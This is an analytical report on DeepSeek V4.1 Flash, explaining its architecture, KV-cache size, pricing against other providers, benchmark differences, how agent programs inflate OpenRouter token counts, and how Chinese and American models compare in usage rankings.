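The refund cannot have affected use of the model from 8 to 14 October, because DeepSeek announced it afterwards. It could have encouraged more use in the following days, including the week of 19 October. But the refund was credit on DeepSeek accounts, which developers could not spend through OpenRouter. If anything, it gave people with accounts at both companies a reason to send their requests directly to DeepSeek until the credit ran out, which would have lowered OpenRouter's count.

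The exception is developers who connect their own DeepSeek account to OpenRouter. They pay DeepSeek directly, so they could have used the credit for requests that also counted in the ranking. OpenRouter does not show how many tokens came from such accounts, but the refund could explain much of the 15-trillion-token rise only if these accounts made up a large part of the model's traffic.

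## How DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processes long prompts cheaply

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decoding). An agent might send 40,000 tokens of code and get back 2,000, so nearly all the tokens are processed during prefill. DeepSeek designed V4.1 Flash for requests like these. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes the September version, and the October version has the same architecture.

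### Two stages with different costs

Both stages rely on attention, the part of a model that lets each token draw on the text before it. As a token passes through a layer of the model, the layer computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the labeled information. The layer compares each later token with the earlier keys and takes information mainly from the values whose keys fit best.

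Most of the cost of prefill comes from computation. The model has the whole prompt from the start, so it can process thousands of tokens in parallel and keep the chips fully busy.

Decoding is slower, because the model has to produce each token before it can start on the next. An answer of 2,000 tokens can take 2,000 passes through the model. Each pass involves little arithmetic, but the chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory every time. They also have to fetch the stored keys and values of all the text so far, called the KV cache. Without this cache, the model would have to process the whole prompt again for every new token.

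The computation per token and the size of the KV cache both grow with the length of the text, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. A long prompt therefore costs more per token to process than a short one, unless the model's design prevents it.

### A large model that uses a small part at a time

V4.1 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Each layer has 384 small networks, called experts, and selects six of them for each token. One additional expert processes every token. The model has 552 billion parameters, but uses only 8 billion for each prompt token and 16 billion for each output token.

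V4 Flash, the previous model, has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for every token, according to DeepSeek's model card. V4.1 Flash is therefore about twice as large, yet it uses fewer parameters for prompts and more for answers. As a rule of thumb, the computation for a token is proportional to the number of parameters it uses. For the request with 40,000 prompt tokens and 2,000 output tokens, that gives:

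- **V4 Flash:** 42,000 × 13 billion = 546 trillion
- **V4.1 Flash:** 40,000 × 8 billion + 2,000 × 16 billion = 352 trillion

The new model needs about 36% less computation for this request. For a 500-token question with a 5,000-token answer, the same sum comes out about 17% higher for V4.1 Flash than for V4 Flash. (Neither sum includes the cost of comparing tokens with earlier text, which matters more as prompts get longer.)

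Using only some of the experts for each token saves computation, but all of them must stay in memory because the next token may need any of them. According to vLLM's set-up guide, the model's files take up about 511 GB, and the standard set-up needs at least 614 GB of GPU memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has enough. Such a server is worth its cost only if it handles a steady stream of requests, so it suits a company selling access to the model much better than a single developer.

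### Why most of the prompt stops halfway

The difference between 8 and 16 billion comes from what DeepSeek calls a causal encoder-decoder. In an ordinary model, every prompt token must pass through every layer, because each layer computes keys and values from its own intermediate results and uses them later to generate the answer.

The first 20 of V4.1 Flash's 40 layers form the encoder, and the last 20 form the decoder. DeepSeek changed the decoder so that its keys and values for earlier text come directly from the encoder's final output. Once a prompt token has passed layer 20, the model has nearly everything it will need from that token and can skip the other 20 layers. Tokens in the answer still go through all 40.

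The decoder still has to process the end of the prompt, because every layer also attends separately to the 128 most recent tokens, and the decoder layers need their own keys and values for this. Each layer's window reaches a further 128 tokens back, so rebuilding these keys and values exactly would require running the decoder on the last 2,560 tokens of the prompt (20 × 128). DeepSeek runs it on only the last 128 and accepts a slightly different result.

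In a new 100,000-token prompt, 2,560 tokens would hardly matter. But agents often add a few hundred tokens to a long prompt that the provider has already processed. Counting one token passing through one layer as a step, 500 new tokens take 500 × 20 = 10,000 steps in the encoder. The exact method would add 51,200 steps in the decoder, while DeepSeek's shortcut adds 2,560 steps.

In its own tests, DeepSeek found that the shortcut had a negligible effect on answer quality. The company simulated the shortcut during the later stage of training so that the model could adapt to it.

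### Searching the earlier text

With ordinary attention, every layer would compare each new token in a million-token text with up to a million earlier ones. V4.1 Flash uses sparse attention, in which a layer attends only to the 128 most recent tokens and up to 512 entries from further back. Each entry represents two tokens in the encoder and one in the decoder.

A small component, the indexer, chooses these entries by giving each one a quick relevance score. Scoring a million entries still takes considerable compute, so DeepSeek also limited the selection step to eight of the model's 40 layers. The first two layers use only the 128-token window, and the remaining 30 reuse the most recent selection.

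Five of those eight layers are in the decoder. The first scores all the earlier text and sets aside a pool of up to 16,384 promising entries, and the other four search only that pool. For a million-token text, this reduces the decoder's scores per new token from 5 million to about 1.07 million. DeepSeek calculates that producing a token takes only about a quarter more computation after a million tokens of text than after 4,000.

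The selection can miss a passage that the answer depends on. DeepSeek acknowledges that such errors could make the model worse in cases it has not tested. According to the model card, V4.1 Flash scored 45.2 before the later stage of training on LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long texts, compared with 44.7 for V4 Flash and 51.5 for the larger V4-Pro. These scores show no visible loss compared with V4 Flash, but V4.1 Flash is also a bigger model with different training data, which could have made up for a small loss caused by the new attention.

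### Where the 890 bytes come from

DeepSeek puts the KV cache for earlier text at 890 bytes per token. The dimensions in its report show how it gets there.

Only four of the 40 layers store keys and values for the whole text, and the others reuse them. Three of the four are in the encoder, and each stores one shared entry for every two tokens. The fourth is in the decoder and stores one entry for every token, so the four layers together store 2.5 entries per token.

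Each entry contains 512 numbers that serve as both key and value. At four bits each they take 256 bytes, and the scaling factors that go with them take another 32. The indexer needs a smaller key of its own, with 128 numbers, which takes 68 bytes including scaling factors. The total is:

2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes

A million-token prompt therefore needs about 0.9 GB, plus a small fixed amount for the 128-token windows. V4 Flash needs about four times as much, roughly 3.6 GB. DeepSeek's first model would have needed about 390 GB, based on the 437-fold reduction the company reports.

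Four bits allow at most 16 values, so rounding errors are large. DeepSeek rounded the numbers the same way during the later stage of training, which let the model adapt to the errors. DeepSeek kept eight bits for the 128-token windows because rounding did more harm there.

A smaller cache lets a provider serve more requests at once with the same chips. The cache for a 200,000-token agent session takes up about 180 MB, so 100 GB of free GPU memory can hold about 560 such sessions, compared with about 140 for V4 Flash. In practice, the vLLM team expects the model's weights and the number of simultaneous requests to limit capacity before the cache does.

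Providers may not get the full saving either. In vLLM's figures, a set-up with four H200 chips has 38.5 GiB of cache space per chip for about 20 million tokens, which works out at roughly 2,000 bytes per token. vLLM's settings for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips specify an eight-bit cache, and the H200 set-up may use one too.

### Keeping the cache for later

DeepSeek also saves the KV cache after a request ends. When a new prompt starts with the same text, it can load the saved data and skip prefill for that text. It keeps this data for at least 72 hours, mainly on solid-state drives.

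V4.1 Flash needs about an eighth as much of this storage as the previous generation, because the entries are a quarter of their previous size and the 128-token windows are no longer kept there. The windows used to fill nearly half of the storage, although programs reused them only within minutes. DeepSeek now keeps them in ordinary server memory for a few minutes. If a program comes back later, the model rebuilds them approximately by processing the last 128 tokens of the saved text again.

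### Memory tables and drafted tokens

Two other components help the model use less computation or write faster. The first, Engram, consists of two lookup tables with 196 billion parameters on top of the 552 billion. The model looks up the last two, three and four tokens in these tables and retrieves stored information about each sequence. The tables are large, but a lookup takes very little computation. The text alone determines which entries the model needs, so a server can keep the tables in ordinary memory and fetch the entries in advance.

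The second, DSpark, speeds up decoding. It is a small add-on that drafts five tokens at once. The main model checks them in a single pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. vLLM assumes an average of about 3.5 tokens per pass in its speed benchmarks, but the actual number depends on the text.

### What DeepSeek charges

宋 gave DeepSeek's off-peak prices for V4.1 Flash as 0.02 yuan per million tokens for cache hits, 1 yuan for other input and 4 yuan for output. V4 Flash had cost 0.05, 1.5 and 4.5 yuan. Prices double at peak times.

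The blog post *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price* lists the same changes in dollars. The table adds the prices of early August from *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI:

| Model and period | Cache hits | Other input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, early August | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| V4 Flash, from mid-August, off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 |
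| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 |

(All prices are per million tokens.)

The September price cuts broadly match the changes in design. In yuan, DeepSeek cut prices by 60% for cache hits, which benefit directly from the smaller cache. It cut them by 33% for other input, for which the model now uses 8 billion parameters per token instead of 13 billion. The price of output fell by only 11%, and the model uses more parameters for output than before. DeepSeek attributed the lower prices to the more efficient architecture.

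The design explains only part of the September price cuts, which came less than four weeks after a large increase. On 16 August DeepSeek introduced peak pricing and raised V4 Flash's prices even for off-peak hours. The output price more than doubled, although the architecture hadn't changed. V4.1 Flash's off-peak input prices are still about 7% higher than V4 Flash's were in early August, and its output price is more than double. DeepSeek's costs may have fallen, but its prices also depend on how much it wants to charge and how busy its servers are.

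If 36,000 tokens of the earlier 40,000-token prompt are cache hits, a thousand such requests with 2,000-token answers cost $1.91 on V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices, including $1.20 for output. The same requests would have cost $1.22 on V4 Flash in early August and $2.45 in late August. Without any cache hits, they would cost $7.20 on V4.1 Flash.

These calculations assume answers of the same length. In the Artificial Analysis tests that 宋 reported, the September version wrote 44% more tokens per task than V4 Flash. At the yuan prices above, its output therefore costs about 28% more per task, even though each token is cheaper.

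DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defined peak hours for V4 Flash as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC from Monday to Friday, and Merge's documentation lists the same hours for V4.1 Flash. In October, these were 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, and 9 p.m. to midnight and 2 a.m. to 6 a.m. in New York. A Chinese developer therefore paid double for most of the working day, while an American developer could work a normal day entirely at the lower prices.

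### What other providers charge

Because the weights are public, other companies can host the model and set their own prices. OpenRouter's page for the September version had 33 standard listings at the start of December, some of them from the same provider. Input prices ran from $0.051 to $0.45 per million tokens and output prices from $0.42 to $1.80. Eleven listings matched DeepSeek's peak prices of $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output.

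Five listings were cheaper than DeepSeek's off-peak prices for both new input and output. One was apparently DeepInfra, which Merge lists at $0.14 for input and $0.42 for output after a 30% discount. Outside companies have no obvious reason to subsidize DeepSeek's model, so their prices suggest that it is cheap to run, rather than that DeepSeek is selling it below cost. Providers also use discounts to win customers, though, so these prices are not proof.

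Prices for cache hits varied far more, from $0.002 to $0.075. This may be partly because some providers lack the equipment to store old prompts cheaply. When DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash, it invited companies planning to run the model on 2,000 GPUs with a storage cluster to get in touch.

For agents, the cache price can matter more than the input price. On the listing with the lowest input price, $0.051, cache hits cost $0.018 and output cost $0.567. A thousand of the requests described above would cost $1.99 there, slightly more than the $1.91 they would cost at DeepSeek's off-peak prices.

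### What changed in October

The October update changed the weights but not the architecture or the prices, so a task can become cheaper only if the model uses fewer tokens. DeepSeek did not say how much shorter the outputs had become.

It did publish new test scores:

| Test | September version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks in a command-line terminal) | 31.2 | 42.3 |
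| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 74.2 | 77.0 |
| ProgramBench (programming) | 20.3 | 29.1 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (programming) | 65.4 | 68.2 |
| Automation-Bench (general agent tasks) | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Agents' Last Exam (general agent tasks) | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 36.8 | 42.6 |

Scores on three tests with images also rose. DeepSeek did not give October results for several of the September tests, including all three on cybersecurity, so it is unclear whether the model improved on those.

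In some of the comparisons, the harness also changed along with the model. In an agent test, the harness is the program that gives the model its instructions and tools and sends the results back to it. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSeek used its own harness in September and Anthropic's Claude Code in October. For DeepSWE, it switched from mini-SWE to Mini-SWE-V2.

The harness can affect scores considerably. In DeepSeek's tests of the September version on DeepSWE, scores ranged from 65.5 to 74.2 across eight set-ups. The October gain of 2.8 points is much smaller than that 8.7-point spread, so the new harness could account for all of it. The 11.1-point gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is harder to attribute to the harness, because the eight set-ups differed by at most 6.5 points on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1. The September version also scored slightly lower there with Claude Code than with DeepSeek's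 harness.

### Why outside tests give different scores

Outside testers got lower scores for the September version on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than DeepSeek's 31.2. OpenRouter lists 26.8 from Artificial Analysis and 19.7 from Vals AI. A different harness could explain part of the gap.

V4.1 Flash has an effort setting from 1 to 100 that controls how much it reasons before it acts. DeepSeek used 100 for its published scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, raising the effort from 25 to 100 improved the score from 82.4 to 90.6 but required roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. Artificial Analysis also used the maximum setting for its score of 26.8. With reasoning switched off, the model scored only 5.6.

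The "high" setting means an effort of 75 on DeepSeek's own API but 50 in the open-source code that other providers can use, according to vLLM. Two testers who both report using "high" may therefore have tested the model at different effort levels.

Limits on time or output also affect test results. According to vLLM, the model can use up a small output allowance on reasoning and return an empty answer, which a test would presumably count as a failure. Testers differ in what they let the model look up. DeepSeek cut off internet access in its coding tests and removed the projects' edit histories, where a model might find the solution.

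The scores may not always measure the same thing. On ProgramBench, Vals AI reported 0.5% for the September version, while DeepSeek reported 20.3%. DeepSeek counted an attempt as successful if it scored at least 95%, and Vals AI may have required a perfect score.

Outside scores were not always lower. On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis gave the September version 39.2%, while DeepSeek had reported 36.8%.

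## How agent programs generate trillions of tokens

A language model keeps no memory between requests. To continue a task, a program has to send everything again, including the instructions, the files and the model's earlier answers. Agents do this at every step, and OpenRouter counts the whole text each time.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent program sends the model its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the developer's request. The model responds with a request to open a file. The program opens the file, appends the model's response and the file's contents to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back. The model then returns a one-line edit. The program applies it, runs the test and sends everything again with the result added. This repeats until a response contains no tool request or the program reaches a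 limit set by the developer.

### A task with 50 steps

A task might start with a prompt of 20,000 tokens. If the model writes 500 tokens and the tools return 1,500 at each step, each prompt is 2,000 tokens longer than the last. The fiftieth prompt then has 118,000 tokens, and the 50 prompts together contain 3.45 million.

Only 118,000 of those tokens are new, because the last prompt contains everything that came before it. The other 3.33 million, or about 97%, repeat text the provider has already processed, so they can be cache hits. The model also writes 25,000 tokens, which brings the total for the task to 3.475 million.

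For a task that starts with *S* tokens, adds *a* tokens per step and takes *n* steps:

- **Prompt tokens sent:** *nS* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2
- **New prompt tokens:** *S* + *a*(*n* − 1)

The first formula contains the square of the number of steps, so long tasks use far more tokens than short ones. With the same starting prompt and the same additions per step, the totals are:

| Steps | Prompt tokens sent | New prompt tokens | Largest possible share of cache hits | Cost with caching |
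|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.1 million | 68,000 | 93.8% | $0.02 |
| 50 | 3.45 million | 118,000 | 96.6% | $0.04 |
| 100 | 11.9 million | 218,000 | 98.2% | $0.10 |
| 200 | 43.8 million | 418,000 | 99.0% | $0.25 |

An agent that gets stuck and runs for 200 steps instead of 50 therefore adds nearly 13 times as many tokens to the ranking, even if it achieves nothing. OpenRouter's developer guides include one on stopping an agent caught in an infinite loop. Splitting a 50-step task into two 25-step tasks cuts the prompt tokens sent by 36%, to 2.2 million, as long as the second task can start without the history of the first.

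Longer tasks also help explain why DeepSeek's tokens grew so much faster than its requests in the week of 19 October. Each step is one request. The average prompt has 69,000 tokens in the 50-step task and 119,000 in the 100-step task, so doubling the number of steps raises tokens per request by 72%.

### What the task costs

The costs in the table use DeepSeek's off-peak prices of $0.15 per million tokens for new input, $0.003 for cache hits and $0.60 for output. For the 50-step task:

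- **New input:** 118,000 tokens cost 1.8 cents.
- **Cache hits:** 3.33 million tokens cost 1.0 cent.
- **Output:** 25,000 tokens cost 1.5 cents.

The total is about $0.04. Without caching, the same task would cost $0.53, more than 12 times as much.

When DeepSeek launched the September version, it said that cache hits often make up a large share of the cost of running agents. In this example, they are 96% of all tokens and 23% of the bill. In the 200-step task, they are just over half of the bill, so DeepSeek's claim fits long tasks better than short ones.

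### How often providers reuse text

Real cache-hit rates are usually a little lower than the maximum in the example. At the start of December, OpenRouter listed a rate for each provider of the September version. Of the 33 standard listings, 26 had rates between 80% and about 96%. The other seven, with rates as low as 31%, handled less than 2% of the tokens. The average rate, weighted by share of tokens, was about 90%.

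Several things can prevent a cache hit. A provider may delete stored text before the agent's next step, or OpenRouter may send that step to a different provider. The agent program may also change the earlier text, for example by replacing a long history with a summary. Providers can only reuse text from the start of a prompt up to the first change, so a program that puts the current time in the first line of each prompt gets almost no cache hits.

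If the rate fell from 96.6% to 90%, the 50-step task would cost about $0.08 instead of $0.04, because nearly three times as many tokens would be charged at the full input price.

OpenRouter also shows the effective input price, which is the average price customers pay after cache hits. One provider charged $0.13 per million tokens for new input and $0.002 for cache hits. With a cache hit rate of 96.2%, its effective price was less than $0.007. The listing with the lowest price for new input had a cache hit rate of 88.2% and a higher price for cache hits, so its effective price was about $0.022, three times as high.

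OpenRouter's page for the October version had no cache-hit rate on release day. The nearest figure is from OpenRouter's newsletter *Cache is Crucial* (8 October 2026), which reported a rate of about 96% for agent traffic on DeepSeek's own servers in September, the highest of any provider. That figure covers all the DeepSeek models the company was running then and predates the October version. The October version probably had a similar rate in its first days, because DeepSeek was its only provider at launch.

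In January 2026, the median provider on OpenRouter reused 44% of the prompt tokens that agents sent, and by September it reused 85%.

### How much of the text do models write?

OpenRouter's ranking combines prompt and completion tokens, so the split for the October version has to be estimated. According to OpenRouter, cached prompt text made up just under 90% of agents' tokens in September, and new prompt text made up most of the rest. Output, including reasoning, was about 1%, close to the 0.7% in the worked example.

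People who use models directly have a different pattern. Output was about 12% of their tokens, and most of their prompt text was new.

Each month, OpenRouter labels every API key (the code that identifies a customer's program) as "agentic", "human" or "mixed". The label depends on signals such as how often the key's requests use tools and how quickly one request follows another. By this measure, agents first used more tokens than people on 6 February 2026. In the last week of September they used about seven times as many.

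EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) put the month's total at 790 trillion tokens. A year earlier, agents' share had been 8%, and OpenRouter was processing about 5.5 trillion tokens a week. Agents' monthly use therefore grew from roughly 2 trillion tokens to 600 trillion, or about 300-fold, while all other use grew about eightfold.

If all of the October version's 33.6 trillion tokens came from agents, these shares imply that it generated about 0.3 trillion of them. If agents' share was 76%, as on OpenRouter as a whole, and the rest followed the human pattern, it generated about 1.2 trillion. In either case, at least 96% of the tokens that put the model in first place were text that programs sent to it.

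Prompts already made up most tokens before agents became dominant. Aubakirova and Midha found that the average request grew from about 1,500 prompt tokens and 150 completion tokens in early 2024 to more than 6,000 and about 400 in late 2025. Programming accounted for most of the growth in prompts, and coding requests often exceeded 20,000 tokens. The ratio of prompt to completion tokens rose from 10:1 to about 15:1 over that period. For agents in September 2026, it was about 99:1.

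### Which programs send the most

On 23 November, OpenRouter's page for the September version gave these totals for the public apps that sent the model the most tokens:

| Program | What it is | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | Nous Research's open-source general agent | 10.3 trillion |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's coding agent | 4.83 trillion |
| pi | a coding agent that users can customize | 3.59 trillion |
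| DeepSeek Harness | DeepSeek's own agent program | 2.38 trillion |
| Proto Agent | an agent for business tasks | 1.97 trillion |

OpenRouter did not state what period these totals cover, so they are better for comparing the programs than for estimating weekly use. All five are agents, and Hermes Agent had 45% of the tokens in the list.

Hermes Agent runs continuously, keeps notes between sessions and can start jobs on a schedule. It can also give parts of a job to subagents, which are separate agents with their own conversations. A program like this can send requests while its owner sleeps, whereas a coding assistant usually waits for a developer to type something.

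Claude Code's second place shows that developers can choose a program and a model separately. Anthropic makes Claude Code for its own models, but developers also connect it to DeepSeek's. Claude Code therefore contributes to DeepSeek's place in the ranking, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came seventh.

OpenRouter's release-day ranking of programs using the October version came too early to mean much. A program called omp was first with 138 million tokens, and the coding agent Cline was second with 101 million. By the end of that weekend, the model had processed 3.72 trillion tokens, more than 15,000 times their combined total. DeepSeek said it had optimized the new version for DeepSeek Harness and for Tencent's CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, among others.

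A few thousand agents running nonstop could account for all of the October version's tokens. On release day, the model generated about 150 tokens a second on OpenRouter, after an initial delay of 1.22 seconds. At that speed, its part of a 50-step task takes just under four minutes. An agent repeating such tasks nonstop would process about 1.3 billion tokens a day, so around 3,600 agents could account for the model's daily average of 4.8 trillion. The real number must be higher, since tools take time to run and most agents are not busy all day.

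### Why a wordier model can rank higher

In Artificial Analysis's tests, the September version wrote 44% more tokens per task than its predecessor, and 宋 reported that the firm called the model's output "very verbose". When an agent uses the model, the effect of those extra tokens on the ranking depends on where they appear.

If the model writes 44% more at each step of the 50-step task, or 720 tokens instead of 500, its output for the whole task grows by 11,000 tokens. Each answer also becomes part of every later prompt, which adds another 270,000 tokens, so the task's total rises by 8%. Some programs remove the model's reasoning before they send the conversation again. If all the extra text were reasoning that gets removed, the total would rise by only 0.3%.

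If the model instead writes the same amount at each step but takes 44% more steps, the task has 72 steps and uses 6.59 million tokens, an increase of 90%. The same rise in output can therefore leave the ranking almost unchanged or nearly double the number of tokens. The averages from Artificial Analysis do not show which case is closer to what happened.

In all of these cases, the model does the same job for the user. A model that solves a problem in 50 steps is credited with half as many tokens in the ranking as one that needs 72, although most developers would prefer the first.

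Developers may have given the October version bigger jobs than the old one. If the work had stayed the same, the shorter outputs that DeepSeek promised in its October release announcement should have lowered the model's token total. DeepSeek trained the new version to build complete projects, such as games and 3D scenes, from very short instructions. A developer who used to ask for one function at a time might now ask for a whole game, which takes more steps and far more tokens. Bigger jobs would fit with tokens growing faster than requests, but there is no direct evidence that developers made this change.

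### Do low prices cause more use?

Cheap tokens make some uses practical that would otherwise be too expensive, such as letting an agent try the same problem several times or check a project every hour. The 50-step task would cost about $1.15 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, even with caching, compared with $0.04 on V4.1 Flash. A developer who runs a hundred such tasks a day would pay about $115 a day for Sonnet 5 or $4 for V4.1 Flash.

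The data on prices and use are consistent with this. Between the week of 5 January and the week of 16 November, the average price per token fell by 83% and spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026).

The article also put price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises for each 1% fall in price, at 5.5 in the second quarter and 1.2 in the fourth quarter up to 16 November. At an elasticity of 1, spending stays the same when prices fall. The latest four-week comparison was close to this, with 39% more tokens and almost no change in spending.

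These numbers do not show that lower prices caused the growth. An elasticity of 5.5 is very high, and the spread of agents could explain much of it. Agents send huge amounts of text, which raises the token count. Most of that text is cached, which lowers the average price per token even if no company changes its prices.

OpenRouter calculated in its newsletter that a million typical agent tokens cost about $0.51 on Claude Sonnet 5 in the autumn, when 87% of them were cached. In January, the cached share of agents' tokens was closer to 60%. At that share, with the same list prices and output still 1% of tokens, a million tokens would have cost about $1.00, so the increase in caching alone would have roughly halved the average price.

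Comparing different companies that sell the same model avoids some of these problems. Among the providers of the September version, the eight listings with the lowest effective input prices handled 52% of the tokens. However, OpenRouter's default routing favours cheaper providers, so this share partly reflects its own rules. The comparison also shows only that price affects how tokens are divided among providers, not that it affects how many are used in total.

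Earlier evidence suggests that a low price is not enough to make a model popular. Aubakirova and Midha found that closed models from outside China averaged 70% of OpenRouter's tokens in the year to November 2025, although open models were generally cheaper. They also found that use of open models jumped when important new ones such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 came out and that the gains lasted beyond the first weeks, so a new release can raise use without a price cut.

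DeepSeek did not change its prices with the update, so a price cut by the company cannot explain the 41% rise in the two versions' combined use in October 2026.

Until the end of October, DeepSeek let customers of its own API run web searches for free from inside DeepSeek Harness, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The normal price was $0.75 per thousand searches, or $0.00075 each. A step in the worked example costs about $0.00085 on average, so the offer cut the cost nearly in half for an agent that searches at every step. But most of these customers' requests do not appear in OpenRouter's ranking.

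## How the lead of Chinese over American models is calculated

In the week of 19 to 25 October, Chinese models processed 93.54 trillion tokens and American models 22.47 trillion, a ratio of about 4.2. 第一财经 noted that these totals cover only the nine models named on OpenRouter's main chart. Six of the nine were Chinese and three were American.

GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 together had 16.62 trillion tokens, so the third American model must have had about 5.85 trillion. It was almost certainly the free variant of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. OpenRouter listed that variant with 5.49 trillion for the seven days to 26 October.

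The totals for the top nine models alone cannot prove that Chinese models were ahead, because models outside the top nine processed the other 72 trillion tokens. If all of those models had been American, the American total would have been 94.46 trillion, slightly more than the Chinese one. If all had been Chinese, the ratio would have been 7.4. Neither was the case, since both countries had models just below the top nine.

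By this measure, the lead shrank in the week of the 801% rise. 宋 reported growth of 29.44% for the American models on the chart and 18.14% for the Chinese ones, so the previous week's ratio was about 4.6. Usage of the October version rose by 29.9 trillion tokens, but the Chinese total rose by only 14.4 trillion because usage of the September version and some other Chinese models fell.

### Counting twenty models

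DoNews adds up the tokens handled by the top twenty models, which together account for nearly 80% of OpenRouter's total. It found that Chinese models handled about 75% of the top-twenty tokens and American models about 25%, both in the week before and in the week after.

The main chart's totals for the second of those weeks are in *环比大增690％，MiniMax模型冲进全球AI大模型周Token调用榜第八！小米MiMo-V2.6-Flash跌出榜单* (2026), a National Business Daily article on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The same comparison can be made for a week in August with *连续15周霸榜！中国AI大模型调用量缘何跑赢美国？* (2026), from 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site in Canada, and DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek暴涨570%登顶，MiniMax等八款国产模型排名齐跌*.

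| Week | Main chart, Chinese and American | Ratio | Top twenty, Chinese and American | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 9 August | 34.25 and 9.17 | 3.7 | 39.2 and 16.57 | 2.4 |
| 12 to 18 October | 79.2 and 17.4 | 4.6 | 95.95 and 31.86 | 3.0 |
| 26 October to 1 November | 99.55 and 20.68 | 4.8 | 116.5 and 38.54 | 3.0 |

(Totals are in trillions of tokens. The chart totals for 12 to 18 October come from dividing the next week's totals by 宋's growth rates.)

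In each case, counting more models cuts the ratio by about a third. In the last of these weeks, Chinese models in tenth to twentieth place processed 17.0 trillion tokens and American models 17.9 trillion. The two countries were about level in those places, so the Chinese lead came from a few heavily used models in the top nine. If tenth to twentieth place split similarly in the week of 19 October, the top-twenty ratio was a little under 3.

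The top-twenty count is enough to show that Chinese models were ahead by tokens. In the week to 1 November, the models below twentieth place had about 39 trillion tokens combined. Adding all of these to the American total would bring it to 77.5 trillion, still far below the Chinese total of 116.5 trillion.

### Requests in the same week

OpenRouter's market share chart counts text requests and groups them by the company that made the model. It gives these shares for the week of 19 October:

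| Maker | Country | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 26.5% |
| Google (see below) | United States | 20.1% |
| OpenAI | United States | 18.5% |
| Z.ai | China | 10.7% |
| Anthropic | United States | 5.5% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | China | 4.7% |
| Mistral AI | France | 2.0% |
| MiniMax | China | 2.0% |
| Tencent | China | 1.8% |
| All others | various | 8.3% |

The text version of the chart has no name beside 20.1%, but the company is very probably Google. Two weeks later, OpenRouter named Google in third place with 13.6%, after a 5% fall in its requests, so its share in the last week of October was about 14%. A fall from 20% to 14% in a week is much easier to believe than a jump to 14% from less than 1.8%, which is what Google's share would have been if the 20.1% belonged to another company.

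With Google included, the named Chinese makers had 45.7% of requests and the American ones 44.1%. The remaining makers had 8.3%, which could reverse the order if enough of that share went to American models.

The balance has since shifted in both directions. In the week of 2 November, Chinese makers led by 47.2% to 38.7%. In the week of 30 November, four American makers had 46.9% and four Chinese makers 43.9%, according to 央广网's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026), a Yicai article on the website of China's national radio broadcaster. But that week, Chinese models in the top ten had 6.4 times as many tokens as American ones.

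OpenRouter's request shares seem to leave out Jev, a heavily used family of models from TypeSafe. Jev returns a choice, a score or a probability, rather than text, for other software to act on, as DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨146万亿创新高，“太空兔”领衔4款新模型入榜* (2026) explains. Two versions of Jev handled 862 million fairly short requests in the week of 19 October, slightly more than the four DeepSeek Flash models did in the same length group. TypeSafe has no entry in the market share chart, presumably because the chart covers only text requests.

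### Why tokens and requests give different results

Sorting a 500-token customer email takes one request. Each step in the 50-step coding task described earlier also takes one request, but its prompt averages 69,000 tokens, as many as nearly 140 such emails.

If Chinese models processed nearly three times as many tokens as American ones from about the same number of requests, their average request was nearly three times as long. This estimate is rough because the token comparison covers twenty models, while the request comparison covers whole companies.

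DeepSeek accounts for little of the difference. The two versions of V4.1 Flash had 27% of all tokens, and DeepSeek as a whole had 26.5% of requests. The gap is much larger for MiniMax and Tencent. The free variant of MiniMax's M3.1 Flash alone had 7.3% of tokens, while MiniMax as a whole had 2.0% of requests. Tencent's Hy4 preview had 4.8% of tokens, and Tencent had 1.8% of requests. Developers were apparently using both companies' models mainly for long prompts.

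Google, by contrast, has about a fifth of requests but no model in the top ten by tokens. Many of its requests are probably short. 第一财经 lists Gemini 3.1 Pro among the three models on which developers spent the most for classification, such as labeling documents and sorting customer enquiries.

Use of Google's models is also spread over several generations of Gemini, which OpenRouter ranks separately. The much older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still handled 89 million short requests that week.

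The number of requests shows how often programs call a company's models, and the number of tokens more closely reflects how much text those models process. Which measure is better depends on the purpose.

### The 26-week run

National Business Daily counted the week of 19 October as the 26th in a row in which Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones, which means the run began in the week of 27 April. Two other reports imply the same starting week: 华侨网 gave 3 to 9 August as the 15th week, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gave 7 to 13 September as the 20th.

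DeepSeek released its V4 previews on 24 April, three days before the run began. They may have contributed to it, but they did not lead the ranking at first. According to a National Business Daily headline of 11 May, the free variant of Tencent's Hy3 preview had kept first place.

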